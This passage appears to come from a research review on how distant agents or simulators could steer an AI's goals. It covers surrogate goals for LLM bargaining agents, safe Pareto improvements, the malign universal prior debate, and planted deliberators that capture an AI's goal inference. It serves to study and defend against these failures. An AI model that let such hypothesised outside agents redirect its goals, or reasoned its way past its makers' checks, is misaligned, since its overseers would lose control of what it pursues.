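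Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the method on AI agents built from language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and wanted the agent to respond to both in the same way. They tried simply instructing the model, fine-tuning it (training it further on examples), and a three-step procedure. In the procedure, the model is prompted first to check whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, then to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and finally to respond. The last prompt need not mention surrogate goals. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure worked about equally well, and both did much better than simple instructions. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects on the model's other behavior.

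The separation matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. A simulated person could do something similar with copies of herself. One copy would read the threat against the surrogate goal and rewrite it as a threat against people, and another would decide how to respond without seeing the original. The second copy would be as frightened as if people were in danger, except that she would probably remember agreeing to the arrangement and suspect that the threat had been rewritten. The experiment used written threats and models that could only give in or refuse, so it provides evidence that designers can build such responses into an AI agent, but little evidence about how a person would respond in a very long deliberation.

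### Improving a conflict without predicting it

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) defined mathematically in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if the parties can be sure of this without predicting how they would have handled the conflict otherwise.

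In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send an army, they fight a devastating war. The countries could tell their commissions to leave the armies at home and treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The commissions then face a problem with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands, but if both demand the desert, nobody dies. Each country makes its instruction conditional on the other's, so neither can cheat by sending an army against an unarmed rival.

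Let Γ be the original game, Γ′ the modified one, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ. The modified game is a safe Pareto improvement if, with certainty, every original player values Π(Γ′) at least as much as Π(Γ). The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

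The countries in this example need visible instructions that bind their representatives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that this requires a lot of insight into how a representative decides, which seems unattainable when the decisions happen in people's minds. They propose commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what happens, and that courts or reputation can enforce. In one version, the players agree in advance what each combination of choices will require them to do, then write their choices on slips of paper. They can play this token game themselves, without representatives or new goals.

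*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a game of Chicken to show how a token game helps. The numbers are the payoffs to the first and second driver.

| Choices | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
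| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so the strategic problem is the same, but no outcome is worse for either driver than in the original game. The improvement depends on an option the second driver would never normally choose, conceding completely, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. If the slips read "dare" and "swerve", the second driver concedes and the first hands over 3 units, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both slips read "dare", a lottery decides whether both really dare or both swerve, so they crash only some of the time.

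Safe improvements become more common when players can make such payments or can promise to destroy some of their own gains. If players can also sell a third party a contract that depends on the result, safe improvements exist in nearly every game that isn't zero-sum. A threat against the deliberators isn't zero-sum, because carrying it out harms them and leaves the outside agent worse off too, so an improvement is possible in principle. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies players who do have beliefs about each other and act through programs that can respond to the other player's program. This is closer to the situation of an outside agent and a deliberator who can examine each other.

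The deliberators would have some of what these methods require. Unlike people on Earth, an outside agent with a faithful copy of a deliberator can read her mind, and with her unlimited computer she may be able to study the agent just as closely. Each could then check the other's intentions by prediction, without having to watch the result. But they couldn't enforce a bargain, because no court has power over both universes. If the deliberator changed her mind after the agent had adopted a milder threat, nothing would make her keep her side. As with refusal, she would probably have to entrust the decision to a program. To give the other something in return, each side would also have to do something in its own universe that the other values.

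### Deference to distant agents

Critch thinks the focus so far on extortionists, whose influence a cautious deliberator would want to minimize, distorts the subject. In *acausal normalcy*, he argues that a civilization should ask what very many civilizations would value or tolerate, rather than fixate on one counterparty, especially one that might treat it badly, as in stories about the basilisk. If it followed those shared norms, many civilizations would reward it at the same time. It can also influence the norms, and it can refuse some kinds of trade to discourage them.

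Critch expects widely acceptable norms to include respect for boundaries, meaning that an agent affects what lies across a boundary only with consent. One of his examples applies directly to a deliberator who studies outside agents. If someone lets another agent affect her beliefs, the agent should give her beliefs that are true and helpful. He also thinks civilizations should take time to decide whether they want such norms to influence them at all. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *acausal normalcy* suggested that agents who try to exploit the norms might automatically drop out of the group that others cooperate with. If so, an extortionist would lose that cooperation as well as the resources it spent on threats.

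Wei Dai, a researcher who has written extensively on decision theory, asked why distant civilizations would settle on norms instead of merging all their values into one utility function. He also suspected that many of them might be AIs that escaped their makers' control, which would make their preferences even harder to guess. Critch answered that merging leaves a civilization vulnerable to another party that might have exaggerated its preferences to gain more from the merger, so each side needs norms about whether and how far to merge. This is a good reason to expect boundaries to matter to agents that negotiate, but it doesn't show that most agents would respect the boundaries of someone too weak to negotiate. Critch himself doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms.

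Bostrom argues that some deference to outside agents may be right. His "cosmic host" is the set of agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilizations, simulators or a deity. He thinks such a host probably exists, since the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, and humans may be living in a simulation. If the host has norms, humans could have practical reasons to follow them, because the host may respond to what humans do. They could also have moral reasons, much as a guest has reason to follow house rules even if they seem odd. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence humans build should be a good cosmic citizen that is modest, cooperative and respectful of those norms.

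On this view, a deliberator who changes her output after studying distant agents may simply have learned how to behave. Protecting the deliberation from every outside influence would then make its conclusion worse. Bostrom also notes that some practical reasons for following the norms may depend on being uncertain about one's own situation, so a civilization that puts the matter off until it is better informed might lose them. The same could happen to a deliberator after a million years of study, so her conclusion might depend on when she considers the host.

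The draft doesn't specify the norms, or even whether the host is unified. Bostrom allows that its members might be in conflict, so that deferring to some would mean being hostile to others, and that the norms might give more weight to powerful civilizations. A deliberator who deferred to such norms could make the same concessions as one who gave in to threats. His argument supports taking distant agents' interests seriously, but she couldn't use it to decide which demands to accept.

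### Telling a threat from a trade

She would also need to know whether she was facing a threat or an offer. Suppose one agent threatens to do 5 percent harm unless she concedes 1 percent, and another offers a 5 percent benefit for the same concession. If both keep their word, the results are as follows, in percent of the future's value.

| | She concedes | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | −1 | −5 |
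| Offer | +4 | 0 |

In both cases, conceding leaves her 4 points better off than refusing, and the 20 percent threshold is the same. She therefore cannot distinguish the two with a calculation that begins after she has discovered the agent. Compared with a world where the agent takes no interest in her, which counts as zero, the threat makes her worse off whatever she does, while the offer can make her better off.

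She can test a proposal by asking what would happen if every outside agent knew that she would never make a deal. The threat would have no purpose, so she would avoid its harm, but she would also lose the benefit of the offer. She could then refuse any proposal whose harm a known policy of refusal would have prevented and consider the rest, which would let her trade without rewarding extortion.

The test is harder to apply when the harm has more than one cause. An agent might run mines where the workers suffer, and offer to close them in return for 1 percent of Earth's future. Paying to close them is a trade if the agent opened them for the metal, since they would exist whether or not the deliberator made deals, but the mines are a threat if the agent opened them because it predicted that she would pay. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade,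 and Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war over this kind of disagreement.

The deliberator could simulate a version of the agent that expects nothing from her and see whether it still opens the mines. But an agent that foresees this check could change its own preferences so that it really wants the mines, just as a party to one of Critch's mergers might exaggerate its preferences to gain more. She would then have to examine why the agent changed them. Investigating more carefully means spending more of her deliberation studying an agent that may be trying to influence her.

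Even a genuine trade leaves someone worse off. The deliberator might gladly give up 1 percent of Earth's future to free the miners in another universe, but people on Earth would lose that share and never see the benefit. If her conclusion defines the AI's goal, the AI should honor the bargain. Makers who would object to that are objecting to their own choice of target, because the outside agent only offered her something she wanted.

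## 2016 to 2021: planted simulations and the universal prior

An outside agent that cannot persuade or frighten the deliberator may still be able to replace her with someone else. It can simulate AIs that receive the same file of brain data as the AI on Earth, so that two kinds of program fit everything the AI has seen. Christiano noticed in 2011 that the choice between them would depend only on their length, but he did not argue then that either kind was shorter. He returned to that question in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), where he claimed that when people use the universal prior to make an important decision, hypotheses in which outside agents produce the data probably have more weight than any others, perhaps much more.

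This became known as the malign prior argument, "malign" being the word for a prior that agents inside its hypotheses can steer.

### From simple laws to a false prediction

In Christiano's example, engineers build a camera for their AI, record the bits it produces, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits, with money depending on the predictions. The intended hypothesis describes the physical universe and then locates the camera within it. The laws of physics may be short, but the hypothesis must also specify which planet is Earth, which object on Earth is the sensor, how the sensor moves through space, and how it turns light into bits. A file of brain data on one computer is no easier to locate.

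The honest hypothesis is long, so a stranger one might be shorter. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four programs that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and her surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. The last simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. The universal prior favors short programs and ignores running time, so it may well give more weight to the program that simulates the universe than to the one that simulates the Earth, because the universe's initial state takes far fewer bits to write down than the Earth's present state.

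Xu uses an invented programming language to explain why describing our universe indirectly, through another universe, can take a shorter program than describing it directly. The language works like Python, except that programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. For almost any task, the shortest solution is to type out the one command that runs ordinary Python and put the rest of the program inside it as quoted text. Similarly, a program could be shorter if it described a simpler universe that simulates ours.

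From there the argument runs as follows.

1. Some very short programs describe universes in which life evolves, and agents with preferences gradually take control of most of what is there.
2. These agents discover that their physics is simple. They infer that their universe has a lot of weight in the universal prior, and some of them want influence elsewhere.
3. They simulate other civilizations to learn where people use the prior for important decisions and what data those people have seen.
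4. They work out which events in their own universe a short program would read off as its output, and they arrange those events to match the data.
5. When the important decision comes, they make the output deviate in whatever way serves them.

Christiano supported the first step by guessing that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could run a universe rich enough for life. Turing machines are idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to a table of rules. Xu made a rough estimate in bytes using Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbors. Hobbyists have written the game in as little as 6 bytes. Xu added 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals. The total was 16 bytes, and Xu gave a range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern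 is the least certain, because Xu extrapolated it from tiny patterns that only grow forever or copy themselves.

By contrast, Xu thought that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that fits the data must be at least that long, so the few hundred bytes needed to specify a universe full of simulators are a small part of the total. But the laws in the honest hypothesis may be just as short, so this count doesn't show which program is shorter overall.

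The fourth step needs an output channel, the events that a program reads as its output. In one of Xu's examples, a program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People who could move iron to the Moon could control this program's output. The program is too complicated to have much weight, so simulators would look for the simplest channels in their own universe, such as the cells that were alive at the start of a Game of Life. They could use many channels at once without changing the rest of their universe.

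The simulators' main advantage comes from the third step. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so simulators can concentrate on civilizations whose language makes the simulators' universe short to describe, instead of trying to predict well everywhere. Xu guessed that between one universe in a million and one in a billion qualifies, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Simulators could then put a billion to a trillion times more weight on each sequence they care about than if they spread it evenly, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Writers on the subject call this the anthropic update.

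Xu argued that a program that predicts correctly and then deviates need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the deviation is not written into the program. The program contains some laws, a starting state and a reading rule, and the people who evolve inside it form the plan to deviate. However, Christiano accepted that some civilizations would go on predicting accurately forever. If only one in a thousand follows a given plan, the hypothesis that relies on that plan loses about 10 bits.

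### Comparing the two worlds

The researcher Wei Dai later reduced the contest to three terms on each side, in a comment that *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) quotes. Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and K(*x* | *y*) the length when *y* comes free. The two hypotheses then cost

- real world: K(physics) + K(its starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to our planet | the rest)
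- simulators' world: K(physics) + K(its starting conditions | physics) + K(pointer to a simulation | the rest)

Dai assumed for simplicity that both worlds have the same physics. The simulators' technology and plans add nothing to the second line, because they develop from the starting conditions. If the starting conditions are about equally simple in the two worlds, the comparison depends on the pointers.

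Suppose describing the physics and starting conditions takes 200 bits in both worlds. Many pointers can follow that description, and shorter ones get more weight. In the real world, pointers to the data the AI has received have 2⁻⁶⁰ of the total weight. In the simulators' world, pointers to a simulation of those data have 2⁻²⁰ of the total weight, because the simulators chose to put their simulations where short pointers lead.

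| | Share of pointers | Total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻²⁶⁰ | |
| Simulators, all effort on this AI | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻²²⁰ | simulators lead by 2⁴⁰ |
| Simulators, 2⁻⁴⁵ of their effort on this AI | 2⁻⁶⁵ | 2⁻²⁶⁵ | real world leads by 2⁵ |

If the odds favor a simulation by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, to one, the AI should be almost certain that it is in one. But the simulators have other targets. If they give this AI only 2⁻⁴⁵ of their effort, the odds become 32 to 1 in favor of the real world, and the AI should put the chance that it is simulated at about 3 percent. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the answer can depend on the number of targets among which the simulators divide their effort, which nobody knows. Christiano measured the reduction from dividing it in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions that the simulators want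 to influence, and called that logarithm rather small. In this example it is 45 bits, which is enough to reverse the result.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* narrows the question in a similar way. Its author at first rejected the argument because the simulators' pointer must also specify our planet, so it seemed to save no bits. But simulators care only about decision makers. A pointer into the real world could land inside a star or a cloud of dust, so specifying a sensor attached to something that thinks takes extra bits. In a universe that intelligent life has filled, a pointer needs few of those bits. The argument then depends on whether specifying the simulators' physics takes more bits than this saves. The author leaves that undecided and guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign" in practice.

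Dai imagined a trillion simulations running in parallel, each a full-scale physical copy of our world with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Having a trillion copies does not by itself make the simulations a trillion times as likely as the real world, because a hypothesis must also specify which copy the data come from. If a 20-bit pointer leads to a building that holds a single copy, that copy gets a share of 2⁻²⁰. If the simulators fill the building with a trillion copies, the pointer needs about 40 more bits to pick one out, so each copy gets about 2⁻⁶⁰ and the trillion together still get about 2⁻²⁰.

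Extra copies help only when they are picked out by pointers that would otherwise have picked out something else, as might happen if the simulators spread the copies through the whole universe. In the example, each of the trillion copies has exactly the weight of the real Earth. Dai could therefore be right that each simulation weighs about as much as the real world, and the trillion-to-one lead could follow, but only if the pointers are as short as he supposes. A single copy in a very prominent place could work as well as many copies.

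Simulations also lose weight when an expected interruption doesn't come, because the AI can rule out those in which one was due. Dai answered that simulators could stop each simulation soon after interfering and reuse the computer to start a new one from the latest untouched state, so that the simulations' combined weight never falls. The 2025 post points out that a complete hypothesis must also specify the moment of interference. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so they become rare over a long enough history, and an AI should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation. But this could take many years, and the AI would suspect interference most strongly at important moments, when a wrong belief does the most harm.

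### Which events reach the output

The share of 2⁻²⁰ in the example assumes that simulators know where short pointers lead. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that they could not know this. He considered a Turing machine with an input tape, some work tapes for computation, and a write-only output tape. A civilization inside the machine lives on the work tapes, which nothing on the output tape affects, so its inhabitants have no evidence about what the machine outputs. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0 in the same situation.

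Cohen gave an example with ten internal states and 80 output instructions, each of which could be to write 0, write 1 or do nothing. Even inhabitants who understood their physics perfectly would have no reason to favor any of the 3⁸⁰ possible sets of instructions. Inhabitants who build a beacon in some special-looking place are assuming that what matters in their physics also matters for the output. Cohen thought a special place was the least likely source. If the output came from somewhere simple, a much simpler machine than theirs could have produced it, and theirs would have little weight. Influential inhabitants should expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their world, which are hard to change and which their neighbors care about.

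He added that people who believed they existed only because their world's output had matched someone's data would want the output to keep matching, because as far as they knew, one deliberate error would end their world.

Christiano replied that the same difficulty applies to the honest hypothesis. A rule that reads the bits from one camera on Earth is only one of countless ways to attach an output to a universe, and it is a very unlikely one because the camera's makers did not design it to be read this way. The simulators only have to write their message somewhere more likely to be read than the camera. They can write it in giant clumps of matter, in the most energetic events in the universe's history or on a quadrillion cameras, and most of these take few enough resources to do together, though the simulators never learn whether any of them works.

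The symmetry between 0 and 1 doesn't stop the simulators either. Suppose they know that the AI has seen a sequence *x* and want it to predict a 1 next. They encode *x* followed by 1 in flashes of light at two frequencies. A machine that reads the frequencies the wrong way round outputs *x* with every bit flipped, so it fails to match the AI's data from the first bit and is ruled out. The machines that read the flashes correctly all predict a 1. The wrong reading halves the simulators' weight, but it cannot make the AI predict a 0.

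Christiano thought the simulators had one real disadvantage, which is that they live late in the history of a large and busy universe, where a short rule has more to choose from. He considered this minor compared with the advantage of trying to influence the output. Cohen eventually granted that inhabitants who write a particular string somewhere make it slightly more likely to appear in the output, though he still expected their control to be very imprecise.

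By then the two had moved to a different comparison. Cohen proposed that the honest side could use its own short program, which would search possible worlds for data that someone will use to make an important decision, and predict those data without ever deviating. This program would get the benefit of the anthropic update without involving a civilization. He then guessed how many bits each side would need.

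| What the program must specify | Cohen's guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Agents with preferences evolve | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun when they arrive | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 |
| They decide to imitate important data from elsewhere | 15 |
| They decide to deviate | 5 |
| **Total for the simulators** | **96** |
| **The direct search program** | **30** |

These guesses favor the honest program by 66 bits. But Cohen gave wide ranges, 18 to 150 bits for controlling the output and 18 to 100 for the direct program, and he soon lowered his guess for control from 40 to 25. Christiano noted that the two decisions together imply that only one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low but defensible. He also thought the comparison was unfair, because if a short program may search possible worlds for important data, another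 may search them for messages that a civilization has left to be found, and the simulators then avoid most of the bits in the first three rows. He was confident that messages are easier to specify, while Cohen's first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

Neither of them wrote out either program, so the dispute rests on intuitions about how long the programs would be. Cohen's objection weakens the original argument by showing that simulators incur a penalty for not knowing the output, but it doesn't show that this penalty is larger than the camera's.

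### Whether a civilization would bother

Christiano retold the argument as a story about our descendants. They spread through the universe and discover that a Turing machine with 22 states would produce all of physics. They have simulated astronomical numbers of civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines. Simple Turing machines don't seem deep or natural to them, so they begin to suspect that they are living in the imagination of someone thinking about such a prior. They decide to use a tiny part of their resources to influence that person. Christiano called the story unrealistic, and meant it to show how few resources the attempt would take.

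The descendants would save the most by acting at random. If they make the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent, and otherwise ignore the matter, their weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Simulators who led by a factor of 2⁴⁰ would still lead by a factor of about 2³³.

Cohen objected that a gamble reduces what the simulators gain along with what they spend. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive for someone, a 1 percent chance of buying them is no better, since she pays $1 on average for a hundredth of a pair. Christiano answered that influence is not proportional to weight. Simulators with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis control 99.9 percent of a prediction, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8 percent. At a hundredth of their weight, they would still lead by 10 to 1 and control about 91 percent. The gamble therefore makes sense only for simulators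 with a large lead. Those who already trail by 32 to 1 would have almost no influence left after giving up another 7 bits, a factor of 128.

Nobody runs the programs in a universal prior, which raises a harder problem for Christiano. The civilization exists only in someone's reasoning about the prior, so its members have a reason to act only if they think, as an updateless agent might, that their choice and that person's conclusion depend on each other. Christiano conceded that the simulators' weight shrinks if few civilizations reason this way, and that the argument fails if none do. He considered the argument most robust when the person reasoning about the prior simulates some civilizations early in their history to see whether they commit to such a plan. Those civilizations then have an ordinary causal reason to commit, because someone is actually observing them.

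Xu considered the objection that civilizations with opposite aims would cancel each other out and, foreseeing this, would not start. But a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilization could outweigh all the others, and different civilizations may care about different decisions. A hundred equally simple civilizations could also trade, or each could act with a probability of 1 percent and take all the influence when it did. Christiano expected civilizations to strike bargains early in their histories and then use just enough computation to keep the honest hypothesis in a minority. From 2024 on, the main dispute was whether they could carry out the computation at all.

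### Keeping simulators out of the AI's thoughts

Eliezer Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion by March 2016 in the Arbital article on distant superintelligences. He described the attack without counting bits. One of his three conditions for its success is that the AI expects such agents to take an interest in its region and to use a logical decision theory.

Yudkowsky's main advice was to prevent that expectation. He thought an AI's makers should try to stop it from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act with full autonomy. He also warned against designs in which a false belief about the environment is enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI should have some check that works directly through its senses, such as a switch the programmers can press, because no distant agent can decide whether they press it. He also hoped for alarms that would go off when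 an AI began to imagine superintelligences planning to hack it.

A commenter on the article called it futile to keep sophisticated AIs from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine. Avoiding such scenarios works especially badly for an AI whose goals are defined by a hypothetical deliberation. The deliberator may spend a long time studying distant agents, and an AI that refuses to think about them will have trouble predicting her conclusions.

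Christiano was more hopeful about correcting the AI's mistakes than about controlling its thoughts. In the article's discussion, he distinguished a weak and a strong form of the problem. In the weak form, an AI makes a few errors because it thinks it may be in a simulation. In the strong form, it is 99.999 percent sure that it is and may make tens of thousands of errors. Makers who correct every error can limit the damage in the weak form, provided that a handful of errors cannot be disastrous, even if they occur in every prediction system at once. He regarded the strong form as a failure to learn, because an AI that has wrongly expected a simulation a hundred times should generalize from those errors.

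The reply he received was that the AI might be right. If a superintelligence really does run a million copies, most of the AIs with that experience are simulated, and a method that removes only false beliefs will leave this one in place. Christiano thought that calling such beliefs true or false already assumed too much philosophy, since it relies on counting every observer equally. The universal prior does not count observers equally, as the example of the building full of copies shows.

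Xu discussed changes to the prior itself. A speed prior, which penalizes long running times, should give less weight to a universe that must evolve a civilization before it outputs anything useful. But a fast program may find its answer by running a slower one inside it, and some universes may produce fast simulators. People could also choose the programming language for their prior based on precise details of their own history. Simulators would have to reproduce that history exactly to learn which language to target, and those who could not would lose the benefit of concentrating on civilizations that favor them. If everyone distrusted the universal prior enough not to use it, no one would have a reason to attack it, but a single civilization that failed to see the danger would be reason enough.

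A long review posted beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* disputed the assumption behind these remedies, that the problem is peculiar to one strange prior. It describes a being that wizards summon to save their world. The being soon masters the local physics, but it cannot explain why it has its particular point of view and not that of a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It works out what kinds of civilization arise in simple universes and finds that many would want to simulate a world like this one from the being's point of view. Although simulation explains nothing about the physics, it explains the point of view very well, so the being concludes that simulators summoned it and sets out to please them.

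According to the review, the attack needs only an AI that favors simple explanations, can reason about other universes, and looks for a theory of its own observations as if it stood outside the world. Such a theory must include a rule that connects the world to what the AI senses. This rule adds complexity, and simulators can make it simpler. The 2025 post also identifies this as the weakness. The universal prior does not assume that its data come from an agent inside the universe, although anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe. The post compares the result to "I think, therefore God exists" as a short proof of religion.

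Xu also discussed a proposal close to a deliberation-based target, Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a utility function and let that function control the entire future. Few decisions would attract simulators more, so Xu expected the function to represent the values of some simulated universe, with perhaps a fraction reserved for human values if distant civilizations trade with one another. The engineers with the camera would at least find out the next day that their forecast was wrong, but an AI that had taken its goal from the prior might never observe any evidence that the goal was wrong.

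## 2016 to 2025: how steering a deliberation differs from steering a prediction

One commenter on Christiano's 2016 post about the universal prior thought the problem was worse than Christiano believed, because it could affect any realistic AI. Christiano seemed to confine it to exotic designs that depend on that prior. The commenter argued that a realistic AI has to model a world far more complex than itself, and can only do so by reasoning abstractly about what the world is like. An AI that finds good reasons to think an alien superintelligence, which the commenter called Mu, wants to simulate it should conclude that it is probably in one of Mu's simulations, even if nobody gave it a universal prior.

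The commenter went on to say that how much this matters depends on whether the AI already knows its goal.

### An AI that knows its goal

Suppose an AI's makers have written down its goal, which is to grow as much forest as possible. The AI puts the chance that it is in a simulation at 99.9 percent, and it expects the simulators to reward obedience with one unit of forest inside the simulation. If its world is real, it controls enough land for 1,000,000 units, and obeying nonexistent simulators would waste all of that land.

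| Policy | Forest if simulated (99.9%) | Forest if real (0.1%) | Expected forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the simulators | 1 | 0 | about 1 |
| Act as if the world is real | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The AI does about 1,000 times better by acting as if its world is real, even though it thinks its world is almost certainly simulated. Obeying the simulators would be better only if it put the chance of a simulation above about 99.9999 percent. The commenter noted that the AI can reach this conclusion without full updateless decision theory, as long as its choices matter much less inside simulations than outside them. Simulators can raise the stakes by offering rewards outside the simulation, as in Matolcsi's offer of ten real planets, but the attack then takes far more resources.

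### An AI that has to find out

Now suppose the makers define the AI's goal as whatever a woman whose brain they recorded would ask for after long reflection. She would ask for forests. An outside agent has designed a planted deliberator who fits the same brain data but would ask for paperclips, and who wants them on the real Earth as much as anywhere else. The AI thinks there is a 99.9 percent chance that it is in the agent's simulation and that its goal therefore comes from the planted deliberator.

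The AI still knows that its choices matter most on the real Earth, but it no longer knows what to do there. If it is simulated, it works for the planted deliberator, and it can serve her best by choosing a policy that its copy on the real Earth will also follow, because that copy controls a planet.

| Use of the real Earth | Value if the goal is the planted one (99.9%) | Value if the goal is the real one (0.1%) | Expected value |
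|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 1,000,000 | 0 | 999,000 |
| Forests | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The stakes are now equal, so the outcome depends only on the probabilities, which favor paperclips by 999 to 1. If the planted deliberator cared only about her own simulation, she would have one unit at stake and forests would win, as before. An outside agent would therefore design her to care about the real Earth, where it already wants influence.

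An AI that counted only the effects of its own actions, and not those of its copies, would be harder to capture this way, because a simulated AI can achieve so little. But an AI that first settles on the most probable deliberator and then pursues her goal would choose the planted one immediately, without weighing the stakes.

The calculation also puts forests and paperclips on a common scale, which the two women's utility functions do not provide. If the AI accepted each candidate's own claim about how much was at stake, an outside agent could plant someone who claims to care a trillion times as much as anyone else. Her goal could then win even if the AI thought she was very unlikely to be the real deliberator. The makers could prevent this by giving every candidate's goal the same total importance, but her goal would still win whenever the AI thought she was the more likely deliberator.

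The commenter's example was an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Mu would try to convince this AI that the people it watches are "mumans", who want what Mu wants and behave like humans only to take over the learning process. If a woman makes coffee every morning, the ordinary explanation is that she likes coffee. A muman would do the same, so watching for longer would not help the AI tell whether she is one. Inferring goals from behavior is hard even without an attacker, because the same actions fit many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. Preferring simple explanations does not reliably identify the right combination.

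### Ignoring the simulations

Another commenter did not see why the AI would be in danger, since Mu can interfere only with the AIs it simulates. If all the copies act as if they were outside a simulation, the simulated ones will learn the wrong goal, but the AI on the real Earth will learn the right one. In the running example, the brain data on the real Earth did come from the woman the makers recorded. An AI that gave no weight to simulations would look for the person the file came from and find her. On this view, Mu has no influence over an AI that does not deliberately open a channel to it.

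The reply was that filtering out simulation hypotheses seems quite difficult because it is unclear how to specify the filter. The commenter who had proposed ignoring these hypotheses agreed that they had overlooked this difficulty.

Simple filters fail because programs in the universal prior have no labels marking the ones that contain simulators. If the makers told the AI to reject any hypothesis in which an intelligent agent produced its data, it would reject the truth, since the makers are intelligent agents and they produced the file. Rejecting hypotheses in which the person it is looking for is simulated would also fail, because the real deliberator is, by the makers' definition, a simulated person too.

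In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, discussed such a filter in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. She suggested that people who knew enough about potential simulators might be able to engineer an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but warned that this might be very difficult in practice. The AI's makers could also define a well-designed AI as one that acts as if it is not in a simulation whenever it is in fact not in one. This definition describes the behavior they want, but the AI still has to find out whether it is in a simulation.

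Another participant in the 2016 discussion agreed that the problem was probably a deal-breaker, for now, for any formal analysis of an AI. The two sides disagreed about how severe it was and whether a deeper understanding would make it disappear. This participant thought that updateless decision theory fixes some of the possible problems, but that something like the universal prior still plays a role in every credible proposal for recovering a utility function.

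### Four differences

An outside agent can cause trouble by making an AI predict the wrong events, making it follow the wrong deliberators, or pressuring the right ones. These attacks corrupt different things and require different remedies.

| | Steered prediction | Planted deliberators | Threatened deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack corrupts | The AI's forecast of what it will observe | The AI's belief about whose conclusions it should follow | The conclusions themselves |
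| Does a sound prior remove it? | Yes, unless such simulations really are common | Yes, unless such simulations really are common | No |
| Does observation correct it? | Yes, after a limited number of errors | No | No |
| Does refusing to yield help? | Only if the AI recognizes the attack | Only if the AI recognizes the attack | Often |

A steered prediction can still do enormous harm. For example, an AI might come to believe that space will collapse within five years unless it takes a series of actions that would rewrite its goal. But the AI has made a factual mistake, which someone who knew more could point out, while a deliberator who gives in to a threat may not have made one.

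#### A sound prior

Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, at first thought the universal prior was sound, meaning that it gives each possible world the weight it deserves. Before he changed his mind, he reasoned that if the prior gave serious weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, and then nobody was attacking anything.

One commenter on his post compared the attack to a bad trade. Suppose an AI's prior overstates the weight of another universe a thousandfold, and agents there offer the AI 1 percent of their universe in exchange for all of its own. If the two universes are equally large and deserve equal weight, the AI values the offer at ten times what it gives up, although the offer is worth only a hundredth as much. The commenter concluded that any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude is exploitable, whether or not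 it is the universal prior. Wyeth's objections to the original argument may also apply to many of these versions, since someone must still live in the overrated universe and want to exploit the mistake.

Correcting the prior would stop this swindle but not a threat, because a deliberator who discovers that an agent in another universe is threatening her has a correct belief. A more accurate prior could even make her worse off by helping her discover more such agents.

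#### Observation

An AI that uses the universal prior can make only a limited number of mistakes about what it observes. Suppose it predicts each bit by choosing the answer with more weight behind it, then drops every program that turns out to be wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong answer and disappears. The total starts at no more than 1, so after *m* mistakes at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. But the true hypothesis always survives. If its weight is 2⁻ᴷ, then

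2⁻ᴷ ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, and therefore *m* ≤ *K*.

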